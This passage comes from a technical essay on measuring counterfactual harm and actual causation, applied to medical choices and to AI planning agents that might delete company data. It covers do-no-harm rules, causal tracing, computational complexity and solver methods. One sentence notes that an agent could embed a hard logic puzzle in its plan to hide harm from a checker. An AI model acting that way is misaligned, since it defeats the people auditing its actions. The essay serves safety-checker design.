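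They argue that this notion fits medical practice better. Doctors often choose between treatments with equal average results, and nobody accuses them of breaching their duty of care because a different patient would have died under the other treatment. They also warn that if policymakers penalise counterfactual harm, "in general, more people will die". For example, suppose Treatment 2 is the only drug and λ is 4. The agent withholds the drug, so 50 patients in every 100 die instead of 20. This spares 10 people whom the drug would have killed, but 40 others die whom it would have saved.

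Anyone who accepts a restriction against killing one person to save five has already accepted that some restrictions lead to more deaths. But Sarvet and Stensrud add that no one can check whether the policy worked, because no one will ever know which patients it spared. This is a strong argument against a large penalty λ in medicine, where the penalty may rest on an untestable assumption. They endorse neither approach, but they want policymakers to understand what each one implies.

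Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl replied that counterfactual reasoning is vital for good decisions. In their example, a randomised trial shows that a drug lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points. By adding data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it, they prove that 21% of all the men would die with the drug but live without it, which cannot be worked out from the average effect alone.

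Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, respond that the added data also show what each man would have chosen. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among the 70% of men who would choose to take it, and raises the rate by 70 points among the 30% who would refuse. An interventionist analysis that takes the men's choices into account therefore also detects the harm, and it shows which men should not take the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that both kinds of analysis detect harm in the same cases if the two sets of data come from comparable patients.

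This answers Mueller and Pearl's example but doesn't make counterfactual harm redundant. The proof concerns what we can detect from trials and records of people's choices. If we also know how a treatment works, we can distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2 when their survival rates are the same. A software agent often has such knowledge, because it can read the code of the job it is about to stop.

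Finding out more before acting is often the best response to the dispute. If doctors could test for the allergy, they would give Treatment 2 to the 80% of patients without it, all of whom would recover, and Treatment 1 to the rest, 80% of whom would recover. The survival rate would be 96%, and nobody who would have lived untreated would die. An agent gains in the same way when it lists the files a command would delete before running it.

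### Blame without counterfactuals about individuals

In 2018, Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a measure of blameworthiness that needs only the probability of an outcome under each available action. For an outcome φ, the blameworthiness of *a* relative to an alternative *a′* is

max(0, Pr(φ | *a*) − Pr(φ | *a′*))

They reduce this number if the alternative would have been a heavy burden on the agent, then take the largest result over all alternatives. As in the degree of blame, the probabilities are the agent's own, but the calculation doesn't use a degree of responsibility.

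If we ignore costs, giving no treatment has a blameworthiness for death of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and each drug has a blameworthiness of 0. When the alternative is the default action, the formula is the same as the lower bound on *h*, so blameworthiness counts only the harm that the outcome rates guarantee. Blameworthiness is therefore easy to estimate from a trial, but it can't distinguish the two drugs. It also misses preemption. If the agent can only delete the data or do nothing, and it is certain that the scheduled job will run, the loss is certain either way, so deleting the data has a blameworthiness of 0.

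### What an AI believes about its own harm

An agent's expected harm depends on its own model of the world, which an auditor may not be able to see. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer could infer about that model from the agent's actions and their outcomes. They assume the agent behaves as if it had a causal model, and that its predictions for each action match the outcome rates the observer sees.

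Under these assumptions, the harm the agent believes it causes must fall within the same kind of range as harm in a trial. The paper's formula uses the recovery rate under the chosen action, but the definition of harm requires the death rate. The formula would therefore put the harm of either treatment between 0.3 and 0.5, although at most 20% of treated patients die. Using the death rate gives a range of 0 to 0.2.

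An observer who watches an AI doctor prescribe Treatment 2 can't tell whether the doctor believes that the drug kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, or that the drug causes every death among the patients who take it. Bellot and colleagues find that an agent's beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Under one common definition, a decision is fair if the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, and an agent's behaviour never rules out that it believes its decisions are fair in this sense. To learn more about an agent that runs commands on a server, an auditor could have it record, before each command, what it expects to happen to the data if it does nothing, and compare those predictions with test runs on a copy of the server.

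## Checking a whole plan for caused harm

Most tasks take an agent several commands, and checking each command separately can miss harm that they do together. Suppose a company has two copies of a file and the agent's plan deletes both. Either deletion alone would leave a copy, so each looks harmless, but together they destroy the file. Checking commands separately can also be too strict. Taking a database offline to repair it leaves users worse off for an hour, even if the repaired database then serves them better for years. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel) makes a similar point about utilitarian agents, which could never accept a temporary loss for a larger gain if they judged every action in isolation.

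### A software agent that must not destroy files

Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 1994. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, describe a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but only by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up to tape. To prevent this, they give the planner, the program that chooses the agent's actions, a constraint for every file *f*:

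(*f* is on tape) ∨ (*f* is on the disk)

No step of the plan may make this false for a file if it was true at the start. The agent need not recover files that were already lost, so doing nothing satisfies every constraint of this kind, and no two of them can conflict. Anthropic's prohibitions for Claude have the same property. Weld and Etzioni also define a weaker constraint that must hold only when the plan ends, and the user's request overrides it if the two conflict. For example, an agent may decompress old mail files to search them, but it should compress them again afterwards.

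When an action threatens the stronger constraint, the planner has four options:

- Disavow: add the action anyway, if the harmful result was already true at the start.
- Confront: if the action does harm only under some condition, make sure that the condition is false when the agent acts.
- Evade: satisfy the constraint in another way, such as by copying the file to tape.
- Refuse: leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

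If a plan would delete a document that is not on tape, the planner can't disavow the harm, because the document still exists. It can't confront the harm either, because the delete command works unconditionally. It must copy the document to tape or free the space some other way.

Weld and Etzioni assume that nothing changes except through the agent's actions. The planner can then find everything the agent did by comparing the state before an action with the state after it. This comparison is unreliable when scheduled jobs, failing disks or other agents also change the state. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a runaway trolley that an agent can divert. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley turns, a planner that compares the two states wrongly attributes that death to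 the agent.

### Three rules for plans

Lindner and colleagues use a planning model with variables, a starting state, a goal, the agent's actions, and events outside the agent's control that happen at set times if their conditions hold. A fact is a variable with a particular value, such as "the data are lost". Each fact has a utility, and a fact is bad if its utility is below 0.

To find out what part of a plan contributed, we run a subplan, in which doing nothing replaces some of the actions. Removing one action can make a later one impossible, and in that case we skip the later one too. The three rules are:

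- Do no harm: every bad fact that holds at the end of the plan must also hold at the end of every subplan.
- Asimovian: for every bad fact that holds at the end of the plan, no other plan could have avoided it.
- No harm as a means: no bad fact that holds at the end of the plan may be a means to the agent's goal. A fact is a means if removing it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would make part of the goal fail.

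A plan that satisfies the Asimovian rule also satisfies the do-no-harm rule, because every subplan is one of the other plans the agent could have followed.

The example of the two file copies shows why the do-no-harm rule covers all subplans. If the bad fact is "no copy is left", removing either deletion from the plan avoids it. But suppose company policy requires two copies, and the bad fact is "fewer than two copies are left". Removing only one deletion still leaves just one copy, so a check that removes one action at a time would miss the harm. Removing both deletions leaves two copies, so the rule forbids the plan.

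Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would miss some harms. Suppose the data are already lost, and the agent restores them from a backup and then deletes them again. The data would also be lost if the agent did nothing, but they would survive if the agent skipped only the last action. The do-no-harm rule therefore forbids the plan. Weld and Etzioni's constraint permits it because the data were already lost at the start.

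This strictness also causes false alarms. Suppose an agent pauses the company's job scheduler, installs an update and restarts the scheduler. A job then deletes the data, as it would have done anyway. If we remove only the restart, the job never runs and the data survive, so the rule forbids the plan. Yet the agent only withdrew a barrier that it had put up itself, which on McMahan's account can count as merely allowing harm. A designer could prevent the false alarm by treating the pause and the restart as one action, so that no subplan includes one without the other.

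### The trolley and the footbridge

Lindner and colleagues test their rules on two well-known dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In their model, pulling only moves the lever. The trolley advances by itself at times 1 and 2, and the lever's position determines whom it hits. In the second dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge onto the track, which kills him. The agent's goal in both is to keep the five alive.

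| Rule | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No harm as a means | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

The do-no-harm rule forbids both pulling and pushing because in each case one man would have lived if the agent had done nothing. It permits doing nothing, since a plan without actions has no subplan that ends differently. The Asimovian rule forbids every option, including doing nothing, because whatever the agent does, some other plan would have saved whoever dies. Designers would therefore need another rule to settle dilemmas of this kind.

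The rule against harm as a means allows pulling the lever but forbids pushing the large man off the footbridge, which matches many people's judgments. If we remove the one man's death from the lever case, the five still live, because the trolley has left their track. In the footbridge case, the trolley kills the five if we remove the fact that the large man lies dead on the track. Doing nothing passes the rule because it doesn't achieve the goal, so no death can be a means to it.

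But this difference depends on how the modeller describes the push. Lindner and colleagues use a single fact, "dead on the track", for both the man's death and his position. Suppose we instead use separate variables for whether he is alive and where he is. If we remove his death but leave him on the track, his body still stops the trolley, so his death is a side effect and the rule permits the push.

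The principle of double effect, which Lindner and colleagues also formalise, gives some protection against this. It includes the rule against harm as a means, and also requires that no action in the plan is bad in itself, that the goal contains something good and nothing bad, and that the final state has positive utility overall. It permits pulling the lever but still forbids the push in the two-variable model, as long as the designer has marked pushing as bad in itself.

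To test whether one effect is a means to another, we have to remove the first effect and rerun the plan, because the order of steps is not a reliable guide. In a 2018 workshop version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob and Alice in turn. Under an earlier definition, any condition that one step needs is a means to whatever a later step achieves, so Bob's wanting tea is a means to Alice's having tea. But if we remove Bob's wish and rerun the plan, Alice still gets her tea, so his wish was not a means to it.

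### Testing the do-no-harm rule on the lost data

The do-no-harm rule gives sensible answers for two of the four variants. It permits letting the scheduled job run, because the agent took no action that we could remove. It forbids disabling the backups, because the data survive if we remove that step. The Asimovian rule also forbids letting the job run, since another plan would have cancelled it.

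In the early deletion, the do-no-harm rule wrongly clears the agent. The plan's only action is the delete command, and if we remove it, the job wipes the data at 10:05, so the data are lost under every subplan. The rule also clears each agent in the double deletion, unless one planner controls both and their two commands belong to the same plan.

The rule against harm as a means sometimes forbids the early deletion. Suppose the agent deletes the data to make room for an update that will install at 10:01 only if there is space. If the command had not removed the data, the update would have failed, so the loss is a means to the agent's goal and the rule forbids the plan. But if the loss serves none of the agent's goals, the rule permits it in all four variants. The rule is therefore a poor restriction for an agent that runs a company's servers, where harm is more likely to be a careless side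 effect than a means to the agent's goals.

### Recording what the agent did

One repair is to add a separate bad fact, "deleted by the agent". Lindner and colleagues suggest similar facts to catch temporary harm, such as when the agent deletes a file and later restores it. These facts become true when harm happens during a plan and then stay true. In the early deletion, the variable *WA* is 1 if the agent's command wipes the data, and we can mark *WA* = 1 as bad. If the agent does nothing, *WA* is 0, so the do-no-harm rule now forbids the plan.

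The name "deleted by the agent" seems to contain the verdict, which is a sign of a bad model. To avoid this, the name should mean only that the command found data on the disk and removed them. We can check this in a server log without deciding who was at fault.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, turn this idea into a method that works with ordinary planners. They give each bad fact *p* a flag, *produced*ₚ, which is false at the start. Any action that has *p* as an effect sets the flag to true, and any action that reverses *p* sets it back to false. They then add a condition to the planner's goal:

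¬*p* ∨ ¬*produced*ₚ

When the plan ends, either the bad fact must be absent or the agent must not have produced it. The planner can treat this condition like any other part of its goal, so it needs no subplans.

The flag is simple, but it covers only direct effects. Turning off the backups doesn't itself delete anything, so the flag stays false when the disk later fails, and the planner would classify the plan as harmless. The flag also stays false in Lindner and colleagues' trolley model, where the lever moves the track and the trolley causes the death. Krarup and colleagues get the expected verdict because their trolley model makes the one person's death a direct effect of pulling the lever. The flag can also be set when the agent caused no harm. If the data were already gone when the agent sent its command, the command would still set the flag because "data lost" is one of its listed effects.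 It is safer to set the flag only when the command changes something, and to use it alongside the subplan test.

The other repair uses the modified definition, which lets us freeze other events as they actually happened. A plan then does harm if a bad fact disappears under some subplan while those events stay frozen. In the early deletion, the data survive if we hold *WJ* at 0 and remove the agent's command, so the rule forbids the plan. For the double deletion, we must also allow changes to the second agent's command and count parts of causes.

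Unlike the flag, this repair needs no new bad fact, and it covers indirect effects. But it also counts a plan as harmful even if it steers a car into a fence to avoid a much worse crash. A designer could allow such a plan by forbidding only strict harm.

### Tracing causes back through events

Sarmiento and colleagues take a different approach, in which we never remove an action. They start from the harm and trace its causes back through the recorded events. They base this on the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The tracing works as follows:

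1. Find the event that changed the bad fact from false to true, after which it stayed true. If several events did so at the same moment, keep them all.
2. If the event was an agent's action, stop there. Otherwise, look up the conditions that triggered it.
3. Find the events that made those conditions true, and repeat until every trail ends at an action or at the starting state.

An event counts only if it changed something. Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate this with a village that draws its drinking water from a river. One factory upstream makes speakers and another makes life-saving medicine, and the equipment that normally cleans the medicine factory's wastewater has broken down. Waste from either factory alone pollutes the river more than the village's treatment plant can handle. If the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, the medicine factory's waste arrives when the water is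 already too polluted, so it changes nothing. Tracing the causes of the village's dry taps then leads only to the speaker factory. If both factories start at once, it leads to both.

The same method applies to the lost data cases. In the early deletion, the agent's command changed the data from present to lost, and the job changed nothing. In the double deletion, both commands made the change at the same moment. In the case of the disabled backups, a failed disk and the lack of a backup together triggered the loss, and the agent caused the lack of a backup. In the case of the uncancelled job, the job caused the loss. It was uncancelled from the start, so no action by the agent is among the causes.

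| Variant | Do-no-harm rule | Flag alone | Rule with frozen events | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early deletion | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2. Double deletion | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden, if parts count | Forbidden |
| 3. Uncancelled job | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 4. Disabled backups | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

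Sarmiento and colleagues object to freezing because it makes us imagine situations that break the model's own laws. They quote Halpern's admission that holding Billy's miss fixed is "sort of violating the way the world works". They want a test of causation that uses only facts and is kept separate from questions of policy. They follow Wright, who divides a legal inquiry into three stages: whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, whether that behaviour contributed to the injury (the only stage that concerns causation), and whether other causes reduce the liability.

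One of their examples illustrates this separation. A man is strapped into an electric circuit with three switches in parallel, so any one of them can complete it. Switch 1 starts closed, but someone opens it just as someone else closes switch 2. Then a third person closes switch 3 at the same moment as a fourth turns on the power, and the man gets a shock. Sarmiento and colleagues count closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power as causes. An earlier definition by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski would also include the closing of switch 1, although that switch was open when the current flowed. Sarmiento and colleagues leave it to the later inquiry into liability to decide whether the person who closed switch 3 should be excused because switch 2 was already closed.

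They do the tracing with a logic program, a list of if-then rules from which a computer derives every conclusion that follows. One part works out what happens at each moment, and another, with eleven rules, derives the causes. A company could therefore write new descriptions of its servers and jobs without changing the causal rules. They prove that the program finds exactly the causes that meet their definition.

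However, tracing can give the wrong answer when an agent did no harm. Suppose an agent moves a scheduled job from one server to another, and the job deletes the same shared data it would have deleted on the first. As in Hall's railway switch example, tracing leads back from the loss to the job's run on the second server, and from there to the agent. Under the plain do-no-harm rule, the agent correctly counts as doing no harm, because the data are lost whether or not it moves the job. To get the same answer from tracing, the modeller can describe the job as a single event that happens if it is on the schedule, wherever it runs. So even a test that uses only recorded facts depends on how the modeller divides the record into events.

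### Harm that builds up between actions

Some harms build up gradually. An agent may start a process that fills a disk over several hours, so nothing goes wrong until long after the plan's last action. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) defines causes for such changes in the situation calculus, a logical language that represents a situation by the sequence of actions that led to it.

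Their example is a nuclear reactor whose core must stay below 1,000 degrees:

| Second | Event | Core temperature | Rise per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 | The cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | Someone measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 | Someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 | 55 |

The core reaches 1,000 degrees at second 22. The last event before that is the radiation measurement, but it has no effect on the temperature. Khan and colleagues identify the conditions driving the temperature when it crosses the limit, and call the event that brought them about the primary cause. Here, the primary cause is the cooling system's failure, which combined with the burst pipe to produce the fastest rise.

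They check the definition with a modified but-for test that removes backup causes instead of freezing them. They replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing and see whether another event has become the primary cause. If so, they replace that too, and continue until none is left. In the reactor, one replacement is enough, because without the cooling failure the temperature at second 26 is only −50 + 35 × 21 = 685 degrees. But suppose nobody had repaired the pipe until second 40. The rupture alone would then have taken the core to −50 + 35 × 35 = 1,175 degrees, so they would replace the rupture as well. Here the backup cause came before the actual one, unlike in the early deletion.

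Khan and colleagues prove that removing all these events removes the harm, unless the remaining events can no longer happen in sequence or the temperature could already rise at the start. They add that this doesn't prove the definition correct, since even a definition under which the last action is always the cause would pass the same test.

A restriction on harm can't rely on primary causes alone, because an agent that burst the pipe would then escape blame. Without the rupture, the core would have reached only −50 + 55 × 11 = 555 degrees by second 26, so the rupture was also a but-for cause. Khan and colleagues leave indirect causes and combined effects to future work, and their histories contain only one action at a time, so they can't represent the double deletion. In separate papers, Khan and other co-authors have recently extended similar theories to actions with uncertain results and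 to several agents acting at once. Halpern and Spencer Peters extended causal models to continuous change in 2022 but, according to Khan and colleagues, did not define actual causes in the extended models.

### A procedure for a planner

In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) built a planner that applies the do-no-harm rule as it searches. It solves a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. In this version, the player can kill a cat by walking or pushing a crate onto its square, and a passing train crashes if a crate is on the tracks. An ordinary planner's shortest solution did avoidable harm in all four test puzzles. In one, that solution took 5 actions and killed the cat, while the harmless solution took 22. In two puzzles a train crash was unavoidable, and the rule did not count it against the player. Benninger's method and the other work on plans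 suggest the following procedure.

1. Generate a plan that reaches the goal, using a model that includes scheduled jobs and other outside events.
2. Simulate the plan until the last relevant event has happened, not just until the agent's last action. If the agent started a gradual process, continue until it stops or reaches its limit.
3. List the bad facts at the end, including any that record temporary damage or damage by the agent itself.
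4. Test whether the plan caused each one. Start by removing every action, which exposes many harmful plans at once, and then try the other subplans. A 22-action plan has more than four million subplans, so the order matters. If a bad fact remains under all of them, freeze the outside events that the plan may have prevented, and try again.
5. If the plan caused a bad fact, try to repair it. Change the conditions under which an action does harm, protect what it would destroy, or replace it. A later action may also undo the harm, so Benninger's planner keeps a failed plan as the possible start of a longer one.
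6. Simulate the repaired plan from the beginning, because a repair can do harm of its own. In Weld and Etzioni's example, cleaning a kitchen counter drops crumbs on a clean floor.
7. If no acceptable plan turns up, reject the request and tell the user which harm stood in the way.

Suppose the agent has to free disk space and plans to delete the company's data at 10:00. In a simulation that runs until noon, the only bad outcome is that the data are lost. Removing the agent's command doesn't prevent the loss, because a job then deletes the data at 10:05. But the job deleted nothing in the original simulation, and if that fact is held fixed while the command is removed, the data survive. The plan therefore caused the loss. The planner then adds a step that copies the data to another disk before the deletion. In the new simulation, a copy survives both the agent's command and the job, so the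 plan passes.

The way a designer writes the actions can cause errors in step 4. In one version of Benninger's puzzle, each move specified its starting square. When the check removed the first move, the player was no longer on the second move's starting square, so the check skipped that move too. It therefore missed a subplan in which the player would have pushed a crate off the tracks and prevented a crash. Benninger found that writing the move as "one step right" fixed this, although his planning software then took much longer to prepare the problem. Commands that specify an exact file or folder could cause the same error for a software agent.

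The procedure also requires someone to have listed the bad facts. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which a person and a language model write ethical rules for a planner together. The person describes the task and names general principles, such as privacy. The language model suggests specific rules, which the person reviews and ranks before the planner uses them. The review is essential because if the list has no rule about customer records, no test in step 4 will detect their deletion.

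## Keeping the computation affordable

Even with a complete list of bad facts, a planner may run out of time to test them, because the do-no-harm rule compares a plan with all its subplans. Each action can be kept or removed, so a plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ versions, or 1,048,576 for 20 actions. At a millisecond per simulation, the check takes about 17 minutes for 20 actions and about 35 years for 40. A planner that tests a thousand 20-action plans before choosing one would need 12 days.

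Freezing outside events multiplies the number of simulations. With ten events that can each be frozen or not, each subplan has 1,024 versions, so the 20-action plan needs about a billion simulations. The causal test for a single command has the same problem, because *m* variables give 2ᵐ possible sets to freeze.

### How hard each question is

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how much time or memory they need as they grow. A problem takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square. Searching through every subset is much worse, because each extra item doubles the work. The tests for causes and plans fall into these classes:

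- NP: if the answer is yes, some short piece of evidence proves it, and we can check that evidence in polynomial time. A witness for a cause is evidence of this kind.
- co-NP: if the answer is no, some short piece of evidence proves it. For the question "Does this plan obey the do-no-harm rule?", one subplan that avoids the harm is enough to prove a no.
- D₁ᵖ: the question has an NP half and a co-NP half. An example is whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly ten members. We must find a group of ten and also rule out any group of eleven.
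- Σ₂ᵖ: the question is whether some choice survives every possible challenge, so even checking a proposed choice can be hard.
- D₂ᵖ: the question combines a Σ₂ᵖ half with a half of the opposite kind, which asks whether every choice fails some challenge.
- PSPACE: a computer can answer the question with a polynomial amount of memory, but it may take extremely long.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and we can translate every other problem in the class into it. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

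The next table combines results from Halpern and from Aleksandrowicz and colleagues, who also report earlier work on the original definition. In the last row, *n* is the size of the model.

| Question | Original definition | Updated definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of events a cause? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, or NP-complete if all variables are yes/no | D₂ᵖ-complete | D₁ᵖ-complete |
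| Is this single event a cause? | The same, because every cause is a single event | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| What is a single event's degree of responsibility? | About log *n* questions of the kind above | About log *n* Σ₂ᵖ questions | At most about log *n* NP questions, if the event is a cause by itself |

The earlier definitions are harder to check because of the second half of their AC2, which the modified definition doesn't need. The second half requires that, with the event back in place, the outcome survives whichever other variables we restore. These selections of variables are the "challenges" in Σ₂ᵖ. The modified definition requires us to find a frozen set (the NP half) and, if the proposed cause has several events, to show that no smaller group of them would do (the co-NP half).

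Halpern uses a simple model to show that even the NP half is hard in the worst case. All the model's variables are 0, and several of them copy the value of *X*. If we change *X* to 1, every copy becomes 1 except those we freeze at 0, so choosing which copies to freeze means choosing a value for each copy. If the outcome changes only when those values satisfy a complicated formula, finding a witness is as hard as satisfying the formula.

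Finding the degree of responsibility adds little computation. We can repeatedly ask whether the degree is at least some value, halving the range of possible values with each answer, so a model with 1,000 variables needs about ten questions. The entry for the modified definition follows from the same method, because a witness with at most *k* frozen variables is as easy to check as any other witness. The degree of blame averages over many situations, but the computer can work on them all at once.

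For whole plans, Lindner and colleagues prove these results:

| Rule | Complexity of checking a given plan |
|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete |
| Highest possible utility | PSPACE-complete |

The Asimovian rule is harder to check because checking it requires comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done, not just with parts of the plan. The evidence that another plan avoids the harm may also be far too long to write down. Moving a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes 1,048,575 moves. Designers therefore have a practical reason, apart from any moral one, to restrict what an agent does rather than require it to prevent every harm it can, since the agent can check the restriction by looking at its own plan.

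### A plan that hides a logic puzzle

Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm check is hard by turning 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a plan. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

We can retell their construction with backup software. All the settings are off at the start, no check has passed, and there is no backup. The plan consists of these actions, in this order:

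1. For each variable, switch one setting on.
2. For each clause, run a check that passes if at least one of the clause's three conditions holds.
3. Make a backup if every check has passed.
4. Delete the backup.

The bad fact is that no backup exists at the end. To find out whether the plan caused it, we look for a subplan that ends with a backup. It must leave out the deletion but keep all the checks and the step that makes the backup. We can also leave out some of the switching actions, and this choice determines which settings are on. A suitable subplan therefore exists exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

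Suppose there are three settings and two checks. The first check passes if at least one setting is on, and the second passes if at least one is off. In the full plan all three settings are on, so the second check fails and the software makes no backup. Leaving out only the deletion changes nothing. But if we also leave out one of the actions that turn on a setting, both checks pass and the backup survives. The plan therefore breaks the rule, although the backup survives in only 6 of its 128 versions.

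A fast method for checking every plan could also be used to solve every 3SAT problem. Ordinary plans may still be easy to check, since most plans on a company's servers contain no such problem and removing one or two actions will often expose the harm. But an agent could write a 3SAT problem into its plan, by accident or to hide something.

### What makes real cases easier

An agent that checks its own command before sending it already knows the candidate cause, and because that cause is a single event, there is no smaller group of events to rule out. If the rule compares every action with doing nothing, the agent also doesn't have to search for an alternative action, only for a set of variables to freeze.

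We can shrink that search without losing accuracy, because we only need to consider freezing variables between the command and the outcome. If a model of a company's servers has 1,000 variables but only 12 lie between the command and the data, there are 4,096 sets to try instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In the early deletion, only *WA* and *WJ* lie between the command and the loss, so there are four sets.

Overdetermination requires a wider search. In the double deletion, neither command alone is a cause, so the agent must also consider changing other events together with its own command. Halpern's results concern checking a proposed set of events, but an agent that doesn't know which other events belong in the set must also find them.

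### Fault trees

Engineers often use fault trees, which are diagrams that show how smaller failures combine to make a system fail. An AND gate fails if all its inputs fail, and an OR gate fails if any of them does. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, July 2026) showed that the modified definition is much easier to apply to these diagrams than to causal models in general. Checking a proposed cause in a fault tree takes polynomial time under the modified definition but remains NP-complete under both older ones.

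Their example is Utrecht's "fish doorbell". An underwater camera shows fish waiting at a canal lock, and members of the public can ring an online bell to alert the lock's operator, who can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to react:

*LockFails* = max(*ElectricityFails*, min(*PublicFails*, *OperatorFails*))

Suppose that all three failures happen, and we want to know whether the electricity failure and the public's failure together caused the lock to stay shut. The check has two steps:

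1. Remove both failures and recompute. The lock opens, because the operator's failure isn't enough to keep it shut.
2. Put each failure back in turn while the other stays removed. The lock stays shut both times, so we needed to remove both.

The pair is therefore a cause. For a proposed cause with ten events, this method takes 11 calculations, although the ten events have about a thousand smaller subsets. It works because an extra failure in a fault tree never makes anything else work better, so if putting back one failure brings down the system, putting back others with it does too. We also never need to freeze any part, because removing failures can only repair other parts, and freezing a part would at most keep it broken.

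Three of the four variants of the lost-data example can be represented as fault trees. The double deletion is an OR gate with the two commands as inputs. The uncancelled job is an AND gate whose inputs are the scheduled job and the agent's failure to cancel it. The disabled backups are an AND gate whose inputs are the disk failure and the missing backup.

The early deletion doesn't fit a fault tree, because if we remove the agent's command, the job wipes the data, so removing one failure produces another. The closest a fault tree can come is an OR gate with the command and the job as inputs, which turns preemption into overdetermination. The fast check then makes the command and the job together a cause. If parts of causes count, the check correctly identifies the agent as responsible but wrongly includes the job. Before using the fast check, a company should ask whether any process would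 have acted only if the agent had not.

Special structure, such as that of fault trees, can also make causes much easier to compute under the older definitions. Under the original definition, an event in a fault tree is a cause if a chain of failures connects it to the system failure and no AND gate on the chain shares an input with an OR gate on the chain. The number of chains can grow exponentially, but Caltais and colleagues give a method whose running time grows exponentially only with the number of AND/OR pairs that share an input. Of 54 real fault trees in a benchmark, only 10 had any chains with such a pair.

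Listing every cause can still take exponential time under the modified definition, because the list may be very long. Suppose 20 pairs of failures all happen, and any one pair is enough to bring down the system. Each cause contains one failure from every pair, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, causes. An investigator should ask about particular suspects instead of listing every cause.

### Giving the test to a solver

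For models that are not fault trees, we can translate the test into a form that existing software handles well. A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula with yes/no variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that there are none. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, translate the modified definition into a formula that combines four requirements:

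1. The outcome does not happen.
2. The context is the actual one.
3. The suspected cause has the opposite of its actual value.
4. Every other variable either obeys its equation or keeps its actual value.

The fourth requirement replaces the search through frozen sets. For a variable *V* with actual value *v*, it is

(*V* ↔ equation for *V*) ∨ (*V* = *v*)

For each variable, the solver either keeps the actual value or applies the variable's equation. A variable is frozen if it keeps its actual value when its equation gives a different one.

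In the early deletion, we require *A* = 0 and *L* = 0, while the context keeps *J* at 1. For *L* to be 0, both *WA* and *WJ* must be 0. The equation for *WA* gives 0. The equation for *WJ* gives 1, but the actual value of *WJ* was 0, so the solver freezes it at 0. All the requirements hold, so the agent's command is a cause. To test the job, we require *J* = 0 instead. The agent's command stays at 1, so *WA* is 1 whether it follows its equation or keeps its actual value. *L* can't be 0, so the solver finds no solution, and the job is not a cause.

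If the suspected cause contains several events, a second formula tests whether all of them are necessary. It lets each event either change or stay as it was. The solver must then check all the solutions for one that leaves an event unchanged, which can be slow.

In tests on a 36-variable model of how an insider might steal a company's master encryption key, trying every frozen set usually produced no answer within five minutes, while the solver took about a millisecond. Ibrahim and colleagues report times under 5 seconds for models with more than 4,000 variables. That figure fits the version that combines the two formulas, but the plain version took up to about 8 seconds. Finding the smallest frozen set, which we need for a degree of responsibility, took up to 19 seconds.

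A year later, *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) removed the need to go through all the solutions. Its method uses a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy some parts of a formula and satisfies as many of the others as it can. Each optional part keeps one suspected event as it was, so the solver changes as few events as possible. The events it changes form a cause, which may include all the suspected events or only some of them. When we ask whether Suzy's and Billy's throws together broke the bottle, the solver changes only Suzy's throw, so her throw alone is a cause.

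They also translated the test into an integer program, which looks for whole numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities and make some total as small as possible. For example, *L* = max(*WA*, *WJ*) becomes

*L* ≥ *WA*, *L* ≥ *WJ*, *L* ≤ *WA* + *WJ*

with every variable equal to 0 or 1. The total to minimise is the number of suspected events that change.

The largest model had 8,207 variables. The 2019 method answered 187 of 224 questions about the larger models, and on the rest it ran out of memory or reached a two-hour limit. The two new methods, MaxSAT and integer programming, each answered all 224, taking at most about 71 and 98 seconds per question, respectively. In extreme cases, they took less than 5 seconds on a question that had taken the 2019 method 113 minutes.

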